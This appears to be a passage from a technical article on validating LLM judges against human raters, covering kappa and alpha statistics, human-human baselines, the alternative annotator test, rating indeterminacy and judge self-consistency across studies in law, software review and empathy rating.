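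Comparing two judges requires an interval for the difference between them. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* compared four LLM judges with clinicians who had rated the same conversations. GPT-4o's chance-corrected agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81, with an interval from 0.75 to 0.87. The intervals for all four judges overlapped, but this does not show that the judges are equally good. If the judges tend to make errors on the same conversations, their scores rise and fall together from sample to sample, and the difference between them is more certain than it appears from the separate intervals. Resampling the conversations and recalculating the difference each time gives an interval that accounts for this.

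The bootstrap fails when a label is very rare. In the study of wisdom-tooth surgery, one response of 120 contained a harmful recommendation, and both evaluators flagged it. About 37% of bootstrap samples would leave that response out, making kappa undefined. In the others kappa would be 1, so the interval would run from 1 to 1, even though the result depends on one response.

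## Studies that compare the judge with agreement among humans

A kappa of 0.60 between an LLM judge and a person is disappointing if two people reach 0.85 on the same items, but about as high as can be expected if they reach 0.55. The human-human value is therefore the baseline. It has to be calculated with the same coefficient and weights, on the same items, because changing any of these can move the value by more than the difference between a good judge and a bad one.

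### Two reviewers of software proposals

*SLR-Eval* (2026) meets these conditions. In this benchmark, AI agents look for flaws in proposed changes to software such as Linux and Kubernetes. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each judge three times whether an answer satisfies each criterion of a rubric. To check these judges, two people independently labeled 28 of the answers with the same rubric, each making 852 yes/no decisions.

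| Comparison | Decisions | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two reviewers | 852 | 89.6% | 0.75 |
| One LLM judgment and one reviewer, on average | 852 | 89.9% | 0.74 |
| Majority of nine judgments and Reviewer 1 | 852 | 92.4% | 0.80 |
| Majority of nine judgments and Reviewer 2 | 852 | 89.7% | 0.74 |
| Majority of nine judgments and the reviewers' shared label | 763 | 95.8% | 0.89 |

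A single LLM judgment agrees with a person about as well as two people agree with each other. The 95% confidence interval for agreement between the two human reviewers runs from 0.70 to 0.81, so the LLM judges could agree with a person slightly more or slightly less than another person would.

The 0.89 in the last row excludes the 89 decisions on which the reviewers disagreed. On the remaining 763, the reviewers' kappa with each other is 1 by construction, so the judges fall short of the human baseline for those items, and the 0.89 does not mean that they outperform people.

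The judges are also stricter than either reviewer. The reviewers marked 27.7% and 32.3% of the criteria as satisfied, compared with 22.4% for the majority of judgments. The majority differed from Reviewer 2 on 88 decisions and withheld credit in 86 of them. The published counts imply that the judges credited 77% of the criteria that Reviewer 1 credited and 69% of those that Reviewer 2 credited. The agents' scores are therefore probably lower than these reviewers would have given, although the judges usually ranked two agents on the same task in the same order as the reviewers did.

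### Thai bar examiners

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners from the Thai Bar Council scored the same 15 essay answers from 0 to 10. Three LLM judges, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, scored them using the same grading rules and reference answers. The mean weighted kappa was 0.71 for pairs of judges and 0.47 for pairs of examiners. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 for the judges and 0.36 for the examiners.

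None of these values measures agreement between a judge and an examiner, which is the agreement that matters for replacing examiners, but it can be calculated from the published scores. The table uses quadratic weights because they closely reproduce the paper's values.

| Mean quadratic kappa | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the other two examiners | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
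| With the three judges | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

On average, the judges agree with the examiners slightly better than the examiners agree with each other. But Examiners B and C agree with each other at 0.75, and no judge agrees that well with either of them.

Most of the disagreement among the examiners comes from three answers that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. The grading rules allow 0 to 1 points for a correct answer with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning, but don't specify which range applies to these answers. Examiner A gave them 1, 1 and 2, while B and C gave them between 6 and 8. Without the three answers, alpha is 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the judges.

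The three judges gave these answers between 5.5 and 7. Akarajaradwong and colleagues then extended the panel of judges to 26 LLMs, and none consistently took Examiner A's strict view. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest, but on only two of the three answers. High agreement among judges therefore shows that they read the rules the same way, but not that their reading is correct. Choosing the judge that agrees most with the panel of examiners also favours the majority reading.

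Three examiners are too few to show how common the strict reading is in the profession. The 15 answers also came from only five candidates, and the confidence interval for the examiners' alpha runs from -0.09 to 0.71.

### Experts, crowd workers and an LLM on empathy

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, studied 200 conversations in which one person shares a problem and another offers support. Three experts, a group of crowd workers and several LLMs rated the support on 21 questions, such as whether it validated the person's emotions. The main comparison used Gemini 2.5 Pro and quadratic kappa. The median across the 21 questions was:

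- 0.58 between two experts
- 0.60 between Gemini and the experts
- 0.33 between the crowd workers and the experts. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20, but its table of results supports 0.33.)

Gemini seems to match the experts, but the comparison slightly favours it. Kumar and colleagues compared the experts with one another in pairs, and Gemini with the median of all three experts' ratings, which contains less random error than one expert's rating. If the experts' errors are independent and equally large, and any two experts agree at 0.58, a fourth equally good expert would get about 0.66 against the median. Gemini's 0.60 is a little below that, and the crowd workers' 0.33 is far below it.

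The medians also don't show which questions Gemini did badly on. On whether the supporter dismissed the other person's emotions, pairs of experts had kappas of 0.35 to 0.51, but Gemini's was 0.17. This question matters more than most of the other 20 for detecting harmful replies from a companion chatbot. On whether the supporter validated the person's emotions, Gemini's kappa of 0.63 was higher than that of any pair of experts.

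Low agreement among humans can mean that the question is vague, as Kumar and colleagues suggest for several of their questions, or that the items hardly differ. Pairs of experts had kappas of only 0.11 to 0.41 on whether replies were fluent, perhaps because most replies were fluent.

The baseline also depends on whose ratings serve as the reference. For six questions, the people who had received the support also rated it. The crowd workers agreed with these recipients more (median kappa 0.33) than the experts did (0.11). Kumar and colleagues caution that both the crowd workers and the recipients may have rated too generously.

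### The alternative annotator test

Comparing two coefficients by eye leaves open how close is close enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that gives a yes or no. It needs at least three human raters and, ideally, 50 to 100 items that they and the judge have all rated. The steps are:

1. Leave out one person. For each item, calculate how well the judge's rating matches the remaining people's ratings, and how well the left-out person's rating does. For labels, the measure is the share of the remaining people who gave the same label.
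2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge matches the others at least as well as the left-out person does, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, which reflects the higher cost of human ratings.
4. Repeat this for every person, and correct the results for the number of tests.
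5. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of people for whom the judge passes the test. The judge can replace a human rater if the winning rate is at least 0.5.

Suppose three people and a judge label 60 responses. With Person A left out, the judge matches the other two better than A does on nine responses, worse on six and equally well on 45. The judge therefore does at least as well as A on 54/60 = 0.90 of the responses, and A does at least as well as the judge on 51/60 = 0.85. With an allowance of 0.15, the judge has to beat only 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, which it does easily. Without the allowance, its lead of 0.05 would be well within sampling error. Passing the test therefore means only that the judge is not much worse than a person.

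This test checks whether the judge represents the group about as well as one of its members does, whereas a coefficient estimates how closely two raters agree. A judge can pass even if its kappa with every person is low, because the people may agree just as poorly with one another. In one of Calderon and colleagues' ten datasets, eight crowd workers sorted pairs of words into 16 kinds of relationship with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.26. A judge that passed on this dataset would be about as good as a crowd worker, but its labels would not be reliable.

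The test has no chance correction, so a judge that never uses a rare label can pass it. Suppose three people agree on all of 100 responses and call eight of them unsafe. A judge that always answers "safe" ties with each person on 92 responses and loses on eight. The gap of 0.08 is significantly smaller than an allowance of 0.15, so the judge passes against all three people, although its kappa with each of them is 0. Calderon and colleagues discuss modifications for imbalanced labels, and safety evaluations would need one.

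To compare several judges, they recommend the average advantage probability, which is each judge's share from step 2 averaged over all the people left out. It is also high when ties are common, and the judge that always answers "safe" would get 0.92.

The test also needs enough items per person. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people rated only ten pairs each, which made the winning rate uninformative, so the study used the advantage probability instead. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes the need for the same people to rate every item. It repeatedly resamples the ratings, replaces one human rating per item with the judge's, and measures how much agreement within the panel falls. Judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations. The paper recommends the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, since below that there is too little agreement for a judge to preserve.

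### German law exams

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) applied the alternative annotator test to German law exams, where graders often disagree. Each of 45 solutions received grades from three of the five graders, who did not know who or what had written it. The highest and lowest grades for a solution differed by an average of 23.9 points out of 100. The main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, had a kappa of 0.60 with the graders' average on whether a solution passed.

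For solutions written by people, with or without AI help, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 passed the test with winning rates of 0.60. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had rates of 0.40, and the other two judges had 0.20 or less. For solutions written by LLMs, GPT-5.4-mini's rate fell to 0, and the other judges' rates also fell. This matters because the benchmark mainly uses the judge to grade LLMs.

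The result for LLM-written solutions may be partly due to the small sample. Each grader marked only about nine of the 15 solutions, and a judge has to do very well on nine solutions to pass. But GPT-5.4-mini's correlation with the graders was also lower for these solutions, at 0.64 compared with 0.76. The passes are also uncertain. With five graders, the winning rate can only be a multiple of 0.20, and the confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate of 0.60 runs from 0.15 to 0.95.

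Nagl and colleagues also compared the judges with the person who wrote each exam task, using an allowance of 0.20 instead of 0.15. They call the larger allowance stricter, but it makes the test easier to pass.

### What a single reference label leaves out

Many validations merge the human ratings into one reference label, by majority vote or averaging, before they compute agreement. A two-to-one vote then counts the same as a unanimous one, and there is no human-human baseline to compare the judge with. Averaging can also produce a score that nobody gave. One of the disputed Thai answers received 1, 7 and 8 from the examiners, an average of 5.3. The three judges gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5, closer to the average than to any examiner's score.

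Merging the labels also assumes that each person had one rating in mind. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines items for which the same rater would consider more than one rating correct. For example, a comment might be toxic under one reasonable reading of the instructions and harmless under another. If the form allows only one answer, people and LLMs may choose differently.

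Suppose a person and a judge agree that 20 of 100 comments are toxic, 60 are not, and 20 could be called either. If the person labels every borderline comment "not toxic" and the judge labels every one "toxic", their labels match on 80 comments and have a kappa of 0.55, although they assess every comment the same way.

Collecting more forced-choice ratings doesn't by itself show why raters disagree. If half the raters say that a comment is toxic, they may hold opposing views, or they may all find both answers reasonable and pick one at random. Guerdan and colleagues prove that these cases can be told apart only if the instructions specify what raters should do when several answers seem right, such as choosing a "maybe" option. They recommend asking raters for every answer they consider reasonable if the instructions don't specify this.

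One study compared ratings where people had to choose one answer with ratings that included every reasonable answer, using 11 rating tasks and eight LLMs. On a toxicity task, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best judge under forced choice, and Mistral Small was seventh. When the ratings included every reasonable answer, Mistral Small was the best, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 was 30% worse at matching them. Whether the forced-choice ranking is wrong depends on how the judge will be used. A platform that needs a single decision on each comment may care how its moderators settle borderline cases, and a judge that settles them differently is then worse for that platform.

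### Judges that disagree with themselves

A judge that gives different ratings to the same item on different runs cannot agree perfectly with anyone. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models three times on each of several benchmarks and calculated alpha across the runs. On MT-Bench, alpha ranged from 0.27 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.56 for Qwen3-32B. Even Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of items.

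The table shows results for SummaC, in which the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with its source. For yes/no ratings, if the variation between runs is random, kappa between one run and any set of human labels cannot exceed the square root of alpha. The last column gives an estimate of the actual kappa based on the published accuracies, assuming that the judge and the people use each label equally often.

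| | Alpha across three runs | Highest possible kappa with people | Estimated kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.59 |

Disagreement among human raters lowers the limit further. If two interchangeable raters agree at 0.75, the limit for Qwen3-32B falls from 0.89 to √(0.79 × 0.75), or 0.77.

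All three models were far below their limits, so inconsistency explains only part of their disagreement with people. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two labels) by 1 to 3 percentage points. Switching off random sampling made the models slightly less accurate than an average single run with sampling. Without sampling, a judge repeats its answers, including the wrong ones, which hides the items it was unsure about.

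A judge's agreement with itself depends on the model and its settings. In the study of 21 judges, the much smaller Qwen3-8B was almost perfectly consistent, despite its position bias. The three main judges in the Thai study had alphas of 0.88 to 0.998 across repeated runs. An alpha of 0.88 limits kappa with human raters to about 0.94, so random variation would hardly affect the comparison, and averaging more runs would barely raise the judge's agreement with them.
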